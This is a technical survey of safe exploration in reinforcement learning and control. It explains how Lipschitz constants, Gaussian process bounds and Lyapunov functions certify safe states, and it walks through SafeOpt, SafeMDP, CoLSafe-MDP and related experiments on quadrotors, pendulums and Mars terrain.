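# Safe exploration with Lipschitz-continuous models and safety certificates

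## The safe exploration problem and what a Lipschitz constant adds

Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unknown system while satisfying a safety constraint at every step of the learning. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, and in control engineering, where the system may be a robot arm, a quadrotor or a car. With an accurate simulator the problem mostly disappears, since simulated crashes do no damage. On a real machine, the learner needs data from new states to find out which of them are safe, but it must not visit a state until it knows that state is safe.

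Many algorithms avoid this circularity by assuming that the unknown function cannot change faster than a certain rate. Such a function is Lipschitz continuous, and the rate is a Lipschitz constant, written L.

### The set-up

At time t the system is in a state x_t, which might list the position and speed of a vehicle. The learner chooses an action u_t, and the dynamics f determine the next state, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t). A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. A safety function g assigns a number to each state, and the learner must keep g(x_t) ≥ h at every step, where h is a threshold.

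Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, pose a strict version of the problem. The learner does not know f, and every policy it runs while learning must satisfy the constraint, as must the final one. It may start a run in any state, but it cannot stop the run to avoid an imminent violation, so it must have a way to stay safe indefinitely.

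The learner still needs to know what to try first. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) calls the task hopeless unless the learner starts somewhere safe, and nearly every method assumes an initial safe set of states, or state-action pairs, that the designer knows to be safe before any data arrive. For Turchetta and colleagues, a single state with an action that leads back to it is enough. The initial set can also be useless for the task. *A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot arm that has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, but starts with settings that barely move it. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) suggests designing a first controller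 from a rough physical model, since most such models are accurate near the operating point and get worse away from it.

### Why one safe state is not enough

A state can satisfy the constraint even when a later violation is unavoidable. A car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a wide wall 10 metres away satisfies the constraint because it has not touched the wall, but braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 56 metres to stop.

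For this reason, the tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) defines safety through sets of states. A set is forward invariant under a policy if the system, once inside, never leaves it. If every state in the set also satisfies the constraint, a system that starts in the set stays safe for all time. When the policy has not yet been chosen, the corresponding property is control invariance, which means that every state in the set has at least one permitted action that keeps the next state in the set.

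Requiring returnability is a practical way to get such a set. Suppose the learner can stay in its initial safe set indefinitely, and adds a new state only if it can find a path back on which every state satisfies the constraint. Then the initial set, the new state and the states along the path together are control invariant, because each state has an action that keeps the learner among them. Without this check, a rover could drive onto a flat crater floor and be unable to leave because every slope out is too steep.

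Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, point out that certifying a state as safe helps the learner only if it can also reach and leave that state without passing through an unsafe one. Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, define a state as safe if the learner can return from it to the initial safe set. For a quadrotor, that could mean returning to a hover.

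### What the constant lets a learner infer

Without some regularity, measurements at safe states carry no information about any other state. A discontinuous safety function could equal 1 at one point and −100 a millimetre away. A function g is Lipschitz continuous with constant L if, for every pair of points x and x′,

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

where d is the distance between them. L limits how steep the function can be.

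Suppose g equals 1 at some point, the threshold is 0 and L is 2. Moving a distance r away lowers g by at most 2r, so g is at least 1 − 2r, which is nonnegative when r ≤ 0.5. The learner therefore knows that every point within 0.5 is safe without visiting any of them. In general, for a threshold h, the radius is (g(x) − h)/L. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) illustrates this bound as a cone with its tip at the measured value and sides that fall away with slope L. The function cannot pass below the cone.

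One measurement certifies only one ball, so the learner has to measure again near its edge to expand the safe region. Suppose it moves 0.4 to the right. If g has dropped as steeply as L permits, it equals 0.2 there, the new radius is 0.1, and the safe region still ends at 0.5. If g is 0.9 instead, the new radius is 0.45 and the region reaches 0.85. L gives the worst case, and measurements replace parts of it with actual values of g. Noise reduces the radius that each measurement can certify. If the sensor can be off by 0.2, a reading of 1 guarantees only 0.8, and the first radius shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4.

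### Two different assumptions

"We assume Lipschitz continuity" can mean two things, depending on which function the learner does not know.

Turchetta and colleagues, Murali and colleagues, and Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024, *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*) assume known dynamics and an unknown Lipschitz safety function. The rover's operators know that the command "north" moves it one cell north, but they do not know how steep the ground is there. The learner observes values of g where it goes and infers lower bounds on g nearby, as in the example above. Separately, it plans with the known dynamics to determine whether it can reach a state and come back.

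Berkenkamp and colleagues, Bıyık and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues assume that the dynamics are unknown and Lipschitz, with a constant L_f. If the learner has observed a state-action pair lead to some next state, then a pair at distance r from it must lead to a state within L_f · r of that one. With L_f = 2, an action that differs by 0.1 from one already tried in the same state leads to a state within 0.2 of the earlier result. The next state therefore lies in a known ball, and the learner may take the action only if every state in the ball is safe. Each further observed transition gives another ball, and the true next state lies in all of them.

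Safe exploration is harder when the dynamics are unknown because errors can build up. With L_f = 2, two trajectories that start 0.01 apart and follow the same actions may be 0.32 apart after five steps. The path back is also uncertain, whereas a learner that knew the dynamics could compute it. The learner can use the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics to bound where it may end up, but not to determine whether that place is dangerous. Yang and colleagues take the constraint function as given.

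In safe Bayesian optimization, a related line of work, the exploration problem has no dynamics. Bayesian optimization tunes parameters with few trials, and in its safe variants g depends on those parameters, which might be the settings of a controller. The learner can try any setting it has certified, whatever it tried before, so it doesn't need to check whether it can reach a setting or return from it.

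### Certificates

A certificate is a computable condition that implies a state or state-action pair is safe whenever it holds. The inequality g(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h is a certificate for x. Other certificates use a Lyapunov function, a quantity whose decrease along trajectories shows that they converge to a goal. A certificate may reject safe points, which leaves the learner a smaller region to work in, but it must not accept unsafe ones. In the example, a point at distance 0.6 fails the test, although g may well equal 1 there too. Prajapat and colleagues call the points they can certify the pessimistic set, which lies inside the true safe set, and those that could still be safe the optimistic set, which contains it.

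The proof that exploration stays safe is often a short induction. In the version of Murali and colleagues, the initial set is safe by assumption. Suppose that all states certified so far are safe, and let l(x′) be a lower bound on g(x′) that the algorithm computes from data. It adds x only if l(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some certified x′. Then

g(x) ≥ g(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ l(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

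The inequality on the left requires L to be a valid Lipschitz constant for g, and the middle one requires l to be a valid lower bound. The program checks only the inequality on the right. The other two are claims about the world, and if either is false, the check can succeed at an unsafe state.

### When L is wrong

Suppose the true constant is 2 in the earlier example, where g equals 1 at the known point. A learner that uses L = 4 certifies a radius of 0.25 instead of 0.5, which is half the radius and, in three dimensions, an eighth of the volume. Everything it accepts is still safe. Bıyık and colleagues note that for dynamics, too, constants larger than necessary remain valid but make exploration less efficient. Exploration can also stop altogether. On a grid with spacing 0.3, for instance, a radius of 0.25 contains no new point.

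A learner that uses L = 1 certifies a radius of 1. If g falls at its maximum slope of 2, it equals −0.6 at distance 0.8, but the learner still certifies that point as safe.

So designers want a value of L that is slightly too large. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests getting it from physical knowledge or high-fidelity simulation. But the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) listed estimating an unknown L as an open question, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) still describes finding an upper bound as "not trivial".

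The steepest slope between two noise-free measurements never exceeds the smallest valid L. Measurements can therefore show that a proposed L is too small, but they cannot by themselves show that it is large enough, because the function may be steeper between samples. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) handles this statistically by fitting a distribution to the largest slopes among random pairs of samples and deriving an estimate that exceeds the true constant with a probability the user chooses. A higher probability makes planning safer but more conservative. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) consider estimation from data unsuitable when no violation is acceptable, because the queries used to collect the data already need to be safe.

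### Gaussian processes and the RKHS norm

Real measurements are noisy, so the learner needs a lower bound l(x) that draws on all of them together. Most of the algorithms get it from a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function. The user picks a kernel k(x, x′), which describes how strongly the values at two points vary together. From the kernel and the data, the model computes a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every x, with σ typically small near the data and large far from them. The confidence bounds are

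μ(x) ± β · σ(x),

and l(x) is the lower end. The algorithm relies on these bounds at many states and at every step. It is therefore not enough for them to hold at any single point 95% of the time. They have to hold everywhere and throughout the run at once, with probability at least 1 − δ for some small δ. A model with this property is well calibrated.

Everything then hangs on β. The formula that Fiedler and colleagues describe as the most common in analyses of these algorithms has the form

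β = B + R √(2(γ + 1 + log(1/δ))).

Here R measures the noise, γ is the most information that the measurements so far could have carried, and B bounds the unknown function's norm in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates. This norm measures how complex a function is relative to the kernel. If k(x, x) = 1, a single kernel-shaped bump of height a has norm |a|. For common kernels, rapid oscillation makes the norm large.

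An engineer may be able to bound a slope from the physics of a machine, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to get a concrete number for the RKHS norm from realistic prior knowledge, except in trivial cases. The kernel's settings can also be wrong. When Schoellig and colleagues fitted models to a terrain profile with a gap in the measurements, unsuitable kernel settings produced overconfident predictions. A narrow band around a wrong prediction can make l(x) too high.

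### Three questions to ask of a method

Berkenkamp and colleagues give the usual reason for assuming continuity, which is that a slight change of policy in a discontinuous system can lead to drastically different behaviour. Yang and colleagues object that earlier work justified the assumption only intuitively.

A safety certificate may cover the next step or all future time, and its guarantee may hold with certainty or with probability 1 − δ. It may show only that the system satisfies the constraint, or also that the system converges to a goal.

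Murali and colleagues prove safety for a known L. In their experiments, they set L = 0.08 for randomly generated grids and kept the same value for slope data from Mars. Their algorithm entered no unsafe state on the Mars data, which is encouraging, but the theorem explains this result only if 0.08 really bounds how fast that terrain changes.

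## 2015–2016: certifying states from nearby safety measurements

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the algorithm from which the others in this section descend. SafeOpt searches a finite set of options for the best one and must never try an option whose value is below a threshold. In one of the paper's examples, a physician choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury wants a strong muscle response, but some patterns are painful. The sensible way to search is to start with patterns similar to those the patient tolerates and work outwards.

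### SafeOpt step by step

In SafeOpt, the quantity to maximise is also the safety function g. Each trial of an option x returns g(x) plus noise, and a Gaussian process turns the results so far into an interval μ(x) ± √β · σ(x) for every option. The algorithm intersects each new interval with the earlier ones for the same option, so the resulting interval [l(x), u(x)] can only shrink. Since l(x) never falls, an option that has passed the safety test once will always pass it.

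The test is the one from the induction proof above. An option x joins the safe set if some option x′ already in it satisfies

l(x′) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h.

SafeOpt then identifies the certified options worth trying. An option is a potential maximiser if u(x) is at least as large as the highest l among the certified options, because it could still be the best. An option is an expander if a good enough result there could certify a new option, meaning that u(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ outside the safe set. SafeOpt tries the potential maximiser or expander with the widest interval.

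In an example with five controller settings at positions 0 to 4, L = 1 and h = 0, the safe set initially contains only position 2. After a trial there, the interval for g at that position is [1.2, 2.6]. Positions 1 and 3 are one unit away, so g is at least 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 at both, and they join the safe set. Positions 0 and 4 are two units away and do not join, because 1.2 − 2 is negative. The Gaussian process gives intervals of [−0.3, 2.9] at position 1 and [0.1, 2.7] at position 3. SafeOpt tries position 1 next because it has the widest interval. The Gaussian process alone would not have certified position 1, because the lower bound of −0.3 is below the threshold h.

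If the trial narrows the interval at position 1 to [0.6, 1.1], that setting cannot be the best, because position 2 is worth at least 1.2. It is still an expander, because a value of 1.1 there would certify position 0, so SafeOpt may measure it again. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified option with the highest upper bound. It sometimes did not try mediocre options at the edge of the safe set, so it never expanded past them and got stuck at a local optimum.

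### The guarantee

No safe algorithm can promise to find the best option overall, because the best one may lie beyond a band of unsafe ones. Sui and colleagues therefore define what a learner could reach if it knew g to within an error ε everywhere in its safe set S:

R_ε(S) = S together with every x such that g(x′) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x′ in S.

Applying R_ε repeatedly to the initial safe set until the set stops changing gives the ε-reachable set. The target is the highest value of g in that set.

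The theorem assumes that g is Lipschitz with the constant L that the algorithm uses, that B bounds the square of its RKHS norm, and that the noise is bounded and averages zero whatever happened before. The initial safe set must contain at least one option, and all its options must be safe. The multiplier must follow the schedule

β_t = 2B + 300 γ_t log³(t/δ),

where γ_t is the most information that t measurements could carry. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe, and after a finite number t* of trials the option with the highest lower bound is within ε of the target. The number t* is the smallest t for which

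t/(β_t γ_t) ≥ C · (m + 1)/ε².

Here m is the number of options reachable with perfect knowledge, and C depends only on the noise. Halving ε makes the search at least four times as long.

The convergence proof first considers a period in which the safe set stays the same. The set of candidates can then only shrink, and always measuring the candidate with the widest interval eventually brings every candidate's width below ε. At that point l is within ε of g at every expander, so any option that R_ε could add passes the test. The safe set therefore either grows or already contains the whole ε-reachable set, and it can grow only finitely many times because there are finitely many options.

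The schedule for β is very cautious. With B = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ only 1, β is about 44,600 at the tenth trial, so the intervals extend about 211 standard deviations on each side. With intervals this wide, an algorithm would need an enormous number of measurements to certify any new state.

Sui and colleagues ran SafeOpt on 100 random functions drawn from a Gaussian process, with 100 safe starting points for each, and estimated L from the gradients of sampled functions. This set-up matches the model's assumptions as closely as possible, and SafeOpt was "very unlikely" to sample below the threshold. They also ran it on recorded film ratings, with the average rating as the threshold, and it very rarely recommended a film that the user disliked. On data from 351 spinal cord stimulations of injured rats, covering 126 electrode configurations, SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable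 set. However, the kernel for that test was fitted to experimental recordings, which a physician might not have for a new kind of patient.

The same paper contains a variant that relies less on L. It also certifies x directly from the Gaussian process when l(x) ≥ h. Sui and colleagues still prove a version of the theorem for this variant, but with a worse bound on the number of trials. They add that in practice one can set L to infinity, which leaves the Gaussian process as the only certificate. Many later implementations did this.

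### Several constraints on a quadrotor

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used SafeOpt to tune a quadrotor's controller in flight. Their only constraint was a minimum level of performance, which a dangerous controller can still meet. For example, a controller that reacts very strongly follows its target closely but also amplifies sensor noise, which can make the vehicle crash.

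*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) separates performance from safety by adding q safety functions g_1, …, g_q, all of which must stay at or above zero. A setting joins the safe set only if it passes the Lipschitz test for every safety function, though each test may use a different certified neighbour. The algorithm then tries the candidate with the widest confidence interval for any function, including performance. The guarantee of safety and near-optimality still holds, but the bound on the number of trials changes because each trial now yields q + 1 measurements.

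In one experiment, the algorithm tuned two parameters of the quadrotor's controller for a one-metre sideways move. With only a performance constraint, the search tried increasingly aggressive settings until a serious crash ended the run. The team then added a limit of 0.5 radians per second on angular velocity, and the search stopped expanding before it violated either constraint. SafeOpt and its extension enforce only the constraints that the engineer specifies, so a poor choice of constraints can still lead to a crash even if the safety proof is correct.

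The team also tuned the controller for flying in a circle. They treated speed as an extra input to the Gaussian process, which let them use data from flights at 1 metre per second to choose safe settings for faster flights, and they raised the speed to 1.8 metres per second.

On the quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues ran a modified version of the algorithm in the theorem. They dropped L because they found a suitable value hard to specify and considered a kernel more intuitive to choose. The modified version certified a setting whenever l_i ≥ 0 for every constraint. They prove that this version is still safe if β follows its theoretical schedule, but say it is difficult to prove that it explores everything it safely could. In the flights they also replaced the schedule with a constant. For the simplest controller they used two standard deviations, and all 30 trials were safe.

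A constant multiplier roughly limits the risk per trial, while the theorem limits the risk for the whole run. If the Gaussian process is right, a setting that only just passes at two standard deviations has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty independent trials of such settings would have about a 50% chance of at least one failure. Most trials are not that close to the limit, so the real risk was probably much lower, but the proof does not bound it. Fiedler and colleagues later showed that shortcuts of this kind can lead to unsafe trials, and proposed LoSBO, an algorithm that relies on a Lipschitz bound for safety instead.

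*Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* (2022) also treats L as a drawback, arguing that the usual way of exploiting regularity adds another critical parameter that the user must set. It proposes using the Gaussian process directly to choose safe measurements.

### When the learner has to travel

A rover cannot jump to whichever certified location has the widest confidence interval, so Turchetta and colleagues adapted SafeOpt to systems that must move from state to state. They called the algorithm SafeMDP, after the Markov decision process, the standard model of states linked by actions.

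SafeMDP assumes a finite set of states and deterministic dynamics that the learner knows. The dynamics need not be continuous, since the Lipschitz condition applies only to the safety function g. Two neighbouring cells could send the rover to opposite ends of the map, and the proof would still hold if the learner knew this in advance.

Let S be the current safe set and C the set of states that pass the Lipschitz test. The reachability operator adds every state that is one action away from S:

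reach(S) = S together with every x such that x = f(x′, u) for some x′ in S and some action u.

The returnability operator adds states in C from which one action leads back to S:

ret(C, S) = S together with every x in C such that f(x, u) is in S for some action u.

Getting back may take several moves, so SafeMDP applies ret repeatedly, each time using the enlarged set as the new target, until the set stops growing. The result is called ret*(C, S). The new safe set contains the states that are in all three of C, reach(S) and ret*(C, S).

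A six-cell example shows what each condition does. Cells A, B and C form the top row of a grid, with D, E and F below them, and distance is the number of grid steps. Let h = 0 and L = 1. The rover starts with A and B in its safe set, and some moves are one-way, as if over ledges. Measurements give lower bounds of l = 1.2 at A and l = 1.5 at B, and the bounds for the other cells follow from the Lipschitz condition.

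| Cell | Moves lead to | Lower bound on g | In C? | In reach(S)? | In ret*(C, S)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, D | 1.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | A, C | 1.5 | yes | yes | yes |
| C | F | 0.5 | yes | yes | no |
| D | nowhere else | 0.2 | yes | yes | no |
| E | B | 0.5 | yes | no | yes |
| F | E | −0.5 | no | no | no |

The safe set does not grow in this round. Cell C (not the set C) is safe and one move away, but the only way back from it runs through F, which might be unsafe. D is safe but is a dead end. E has a way back, but the rover cannot reach it from A or B.

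Now suppose the rover measures again at B and l(B) rises to 2. F is two steps from B, so its lower bound is 0 and it passes the test. The first application of ret adds E, which leads to B. The second adds F, which leads to E, and the third adds C, which leads to F. C now meets all the conditions and joins the safe set. F becomes reachable in the next round, and E in the round after that. D never joins the safe set, however accurately the rover measures it.

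Once it has a safe set, SafeMDP works much like SafeOpt without the maximisers. It finds the expanders, chooses the one with the widest interval and moves the agent there along the shortest safe path. When safety depends on the action as well as the state, as it does on a slope, Turchetta and colleagues add an intermediate state for each action and run the same algorithm on the larger model.

Their theorem needs the assumptions of SafeOpt and also requires that the rover can travel between any two states of the initial safe set without leaving it. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state the rover visits is then safe. After a finite number of measurements, the safe set contains every state that a learner could certify with an error of ε, and no state that a learner with perfect knowledge could not certify. The theorem bounds the number of measurements but not the number of moves. The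 rover may drive a long way between measurements because the most uncertain expander may be on the far side of the safe set. SageMPC, from 2024, is designed for the same kind of complete exploration in nonlinear systems with continuous states.

### The Mars terrain experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model made from satellite images of Mars. The area measured 120 by 70 metres, divided into cells of one square metre. It had a fairly flat region where the rover started, a hill it could not climb, and a crater it could enter but not leave. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but they set the threshold at 25 degrees, which allows a rise of 47 centimetres per cell instead of 58.

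Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted an unsafe move. SafeMDP attempted none and explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach. Without the return condition, the rover soon got stuck in a state with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety test, it set off across the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. A rover that chose its actions at random also attempted an unsafe move. A version that measured the most uncertain safe move, whether or not it was an expander, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area. The comparison is good evidence that the rover needs both the safety test and the return condition, and that measuring expanders saves a lot of time.

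The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem. As on the quadrotor, the program certified moves directly with the Gaussian process intervals and used L only to find expanders. Turchetta and colleagues also fixed β at 2, which by their formula means about 1.4 standard deviations on each side. If the Gaussian process is right, a move that just passes has about an 8% chance of being steeper than 25 degrees, although the margin up to 30 degrees offers some protection. They had to tune the kernel too, because more cautious settings would not have generalised to neighbouring cells on a one-metre grid. In effect, the experiment showed that a well-chosen Gaussian process predicts slopes well on this piece of terrain.

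### Replacing the Gaussian process with a local average

The computation needed for an exact Gaussian process update grows with the cube of the number of measurements, which is a problem for a rover with a small computer. CoLSafe-MDP, which Murali and colleagues published in September 2026, keeps the safe-set rule and the reachability and returnability operators, but estimates g(x) by averaging the measurements within a distance λ of x, where λ is the bandwidth. This is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a standard tool from the 1960s.

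The error bound is short enough to derive. Suppose the learner has taken measurements y_i = g(x_i) + ω_i, where ω_i is noise, and gives each one within the bandwidth a weight w_i, with weights that sum to 1. The error of the average is

Σ w_i y_i − g(x) = Σ w_i (g(x_i) − g(x)) + Σ w_i ω_i.

Every x_i in the sum is within λ of x, so by the Lipschitz condition each difference g(x_i) − g(x) is at most Lλ in size, and so is their weighted average. This part of the bound, the bias, does not come from noise, so more data cannot remove it. For example, if every measurement came from the uphill side of x, the average would stay too high no matter how many measurements there were.

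The noise part does shrink, because independent errors tend to cancel. With N measurements of equal weight, Murali and colleagues bound the total error by

Lλ + (σ/N) · √(1 + N) · √(2 ln(2n√(1 + N)/δ)),

where σ measures the noise and n is the number of states. The factor 2n is there because the bound has to hold at every state and for two functions, the safety function and the reward. They allow each of these 2n bounds to fail with probability δ/(2n), so the chance that any of them fails is at most δ.

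The experiments on a 20 × 20 grid used L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05. With these values, one measurement gives an error bound of about 0.33, a hundred give 0.10, and ten thousand give 0.082, approaching a limit of 0.08. A smaller bandwidth would lower this limit, but fewer measurements would fall within the bandwidth, so the noise part of the bound would shrink more slowly.

This limit reduces the number of states the learner can certify. Even with unlimited data, the average can be too low by Lλ, and the algorithm subtracts another Lλ to get l(x). It then subtracts L times the distance to the state it wants to certify. The learner may therefore need g to exceed the threshold by 0.24 to be sure of certifying a state one unit away, whereas a learner with perfect knowledge of g would need only 0.08. The bias also limits the guarantee for the reward. After exploring, CoLSafe-MDP follows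 a policy whose total discounted reward is provably within 2b/(1 − γ) of the best safe policy's, where b is the target for the error bound and γ here is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and b above 0.08, the guarantee allows a gap of at least 16, when a reward of 1 at every step would total 100.

In exchange, the proof needs no bound on the RKHS norm, only L and a bound on the noise.

CoLSafe-MDP's updates take constant time. The program stores running totals for each state, including the sum of the weights and the weighted sum of the measurements. A new measurement changes the totals only for states within the bandwidth, so the millionth update takes no longer than the first. On a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain, exploration took 0.79 seconds with CoLSafe-MDP and 10.73 seconds with SNO-MDP, a Gaussian process method from 2020 that builds on SafeMDP. Murali and colleagues report 1,979 certified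 safe states for CoLSafe-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP. SNO-MDP also entered one unsafe state.

One would expect the speed advantage from the algorithm's design, but the count of safe states is harder to accept as reported. A 40 × 40 grid has 1,600 cells, and one-sixth were unsafe, so no method could correctly certify more than about 1,330 different cells. Part of the gap also arises because the version of SNO-MDP in the comparison deliberately stops expanding once its best policy heads for the interior of the safe set. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their method expands more cautiously and needs more iterations, though each takes much less computation.

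### Slipping, and the path between two states

SafeMDP and CoLSafe-MDP both assume that a command always has the same result, but a real rover may skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by assuming that the learner knows only the probability of each possible next state.

On a finite grid, they change the operators so that a move counts as safe only if every state where the rover could land is safe and has a way back. In the six-cell example, suppose a rover at A that tries to move to B sometimes slides into D. The move is then forbidden, however rare the slide, because D has no exit. The rover must also be able to return despite slips. From each state, there must be an action that has some chance of making progress towards the old safe set and no chance of leaving the region from which return is possible. Since the grid is finite, a rover that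 keeps taking these actions will get back with probability 1.

They tested this in 80 simulated runs in which the rover made its intended move only 35% of the time and otherwise slid diagonally to either side. Their method reached the goal every time without a violation. A 2019 successor of SafeMDP that ignores slipping reached the goal in 35% of runs and violated the constraint in the other 65%, even though they had modified it to check its next intended state and replan.

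In a continuous space, the robot also passes through the states between those the planner checks. Two neighbouring states can both be safe even when there is a hazard between them.

The Lipschitz constant limits how bad the middle can be. Suppose that g is at least h′ at both ends of a straight step of length d. A point at distance s from one end is at distance d − s from the other, so g there is at least h′ − L · s and also at least h′ − L · (d − s). The nearer end gives the better bound, and the nearer end is never more than d/2 away. Everywhere on the step, therefore,

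g ≥ h′ − L · d/2.

To keep g ≥ h along the whole path, the planner must use the stricter threshold h′ = h + L · d_max/2, where d_max is the longest step. With L = 2 and steps of up to 0.3, the threshold rises by 0.3. Shinde and colleagues measure danger instead of safety, so their threshold falls by the same amount. Shorter steps reduce the correction but give the planner more states to check.

The derivation depends on straight-line distance, for which the lengths of the two parts of a step add up to the length of the whole. Shinde and colleagues define distance through the kernel, so the parts can add up to more than the whole. For a standard Gaussian kernel, two points that are two length scales apart have a kernel distance of 1.32. Half of that is 0.66, but the midpoint is 0.89 from each end, so the correction is too small. The difference almost vanishes for steps much shorter than the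 length scale, and using a Lipschitz constant for straight-line distance removes it. The correction also requires a maximum step length, but their motion model has unbounded Gaussian noise, although they cut the noise off at three standard deviations in the simulations.

The continuous version of the method does not guarantee the robot a way back, so the robot may stay safe but get stuck. Tracking the sets needed for that guarantee would take too much computation. The method also certifies states using only the Gaussian process. In 425 simulated runs, it violated the constraint 6.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the method that ignores slipping. It reached the goal in 70% of runs, compared with 42%. Shinde and colleagues attribute the remaining violations and failures mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian process settings.

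The program could also narrow its confidence intervals whenever it ran out of places to go. With this change, success rose to 88% and violations to 9.9%. In another simulation, a robot arm had to push its way past containers of unknown weight without tipping any more than 18 degrees. Assuming slightly more randomness in the motion reduced violations from 3.6% to none in 55 runs, but it also reduced the share of runs in which the arm reached its goal from 82% to 76%.

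## 2016–2017: Lyapunov functions as certificates for unknown dynamics

SafeMDP can plan a way back to its safe set because it is given the state that each action leads to. When the dynamics are unknown, a learner needs another way to show that it can recover from a new state. Control theory offers a controller that works near a goal state and a Lyapunov function that shows how far from the goal the controller still works.

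A Lyapunov function v is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, the total energy is often a good choice. The states with v(x) ≤ c form a level set, V(c). If the controller makes v fall from every state in V(c) except the goal, the system cannot leave V(c), because leaving would require v to rise above c. V(c) is therefore forward invariant. If the dynamics are also continuous, every trajectory that starts in V(c) converges to the goal. A forward invariant set with this property is called a region of attraction.

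For a pendulum that a motor balances upright, the region of attraction contains the angles and speeds from which the motor can bring it back upright. Outside the region, the pendulum falls. The methods in this section treat leaving the region as the safety violation. Berkenkamp's doctoral thesis, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), adds constraints such as forbidden positions by keeping the level c below the smallest value of the Lyapunov function v at any forbidden state.

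### Learning how far a fixed controller works

Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, keep one controller throughout and learn how large its region of attraction is. The designer supplies v, a rough model of the dynamics and a small level set S₀ in which the controller certainly works. Time is continuous, so the dynamics give the rate at which the state changes. This rate is the model's prediction plus an unknown error, which a Gaussian process learns from measurements. In one dimension, v changes at the rate

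v̇(x) = v′(x) · (prediction + error),

where v′ is the slope of v. Suppose v(x) = x² and the model predicts a rate of −0.5 at x = 0.5, where the slope is 1. If the Gaussian process puts the error between −0.1 and 0.3, then v̇ is between −0.6 and −0.2, so v is falling there.

A computer cannot check every state in a continuous space, so the method checks a grid. Suppose L is a Lipschitz constant for v̇ and every state is within τ/2 of a grid point. If the upper end of the interval for v̇ is below −Lτ at a grid point, v̇ is negative at every state within τ/2 of that point, because v̇ can rise by at most Lτ/2 over that distance. In each round, the learner finds the largest c for which every grid point in V(c) passes this test. It then measures the dynamics at the most uncertain state in S₀ or V(c) and updates the Gaussian process.

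Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned set always lies inside the true region of attraction. They also prove that a variant that expands the set with the Lipschitz constant, as SafeOpt does, finds the largest level set a learner could certify with an error of ε. Both proofs assume a bound on the RKHS norm of the unknown error. That bound determines the width of the intervals and also contributes to L, so a bound that is too small can make both the intervals too narrow and the margin too small.

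They tested the method on a simulated pendulum with a mass of 0.15 kilograms and a length of half a metre. Its motor was too weak to recover from angles beyond 30 degrees. The rough model was linear, ignored friction and had a mass 0.05 kilograms too low. The region of attraction computed from this model alone included states from which the real pendulum would fall. The learner's initial set contained angles up to 5 degrees and speeds up to 10 degrees per second. After 100 measurements, its estimate of the region was larger than this set but still inside the true region. The estimate was smaller than the true region partly because of the margin Lτ, which a finer grid would reduce. As on the quadrotor, the program used intervals of two standard deviations instead of the width in the theorem.

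The method needs measurements of how fast the state is changing, which Berkenkamp calls restrictive in general. A version with discrete time steps would need only the states. But it would have to pass an uncertain next state through v, which is usually nonlinear, so the result would no longer be Gaussian. The 2016 paper suggested approximations for this step.

### The certificate for discrete time steps

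In 2017, Berkenkamp and colleagues solved this problem with another Lipschitz bound and also let the learner improve its controller. Their decrease condition compares v before and after one step:

v(f(x, π(x))) < v(x) for every x in V(c) except the goal.

They assume that the dynamics, the policy and v are Lipschitz continuous with constants L_f, L_π and L_v. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate. The learned model must be well calibrated, but for the safety theorem it need not be a Gaussian process. It predicts a next state μ(x, u), and the true one is within βσ(x, u) of it. Since v changes by at most L_v times the distance between two states,

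v(μ(x, u)) − L_v · βσ(x, u) ≤ v(f(x, u)) ≤ v(μ(x, u)) + L_v · βσ(x, u).

For example, let v(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, where the slope never exceeds 2, so L_v = 2. If the predicted next state is 0.4 and βσ is 0.02, then v at the next state is between 0.12 and 0.20. Squaring the endpoints 0.38 and 0.42 gives the narrower range 0.144 to 0.176, so the Lipschitz bound is valid but loose. As in SafeOpt, the theoretical algorithm intersects the intervals from successive rounds. Let U_n(x, u) be the upper end of this intersection after n rounds.

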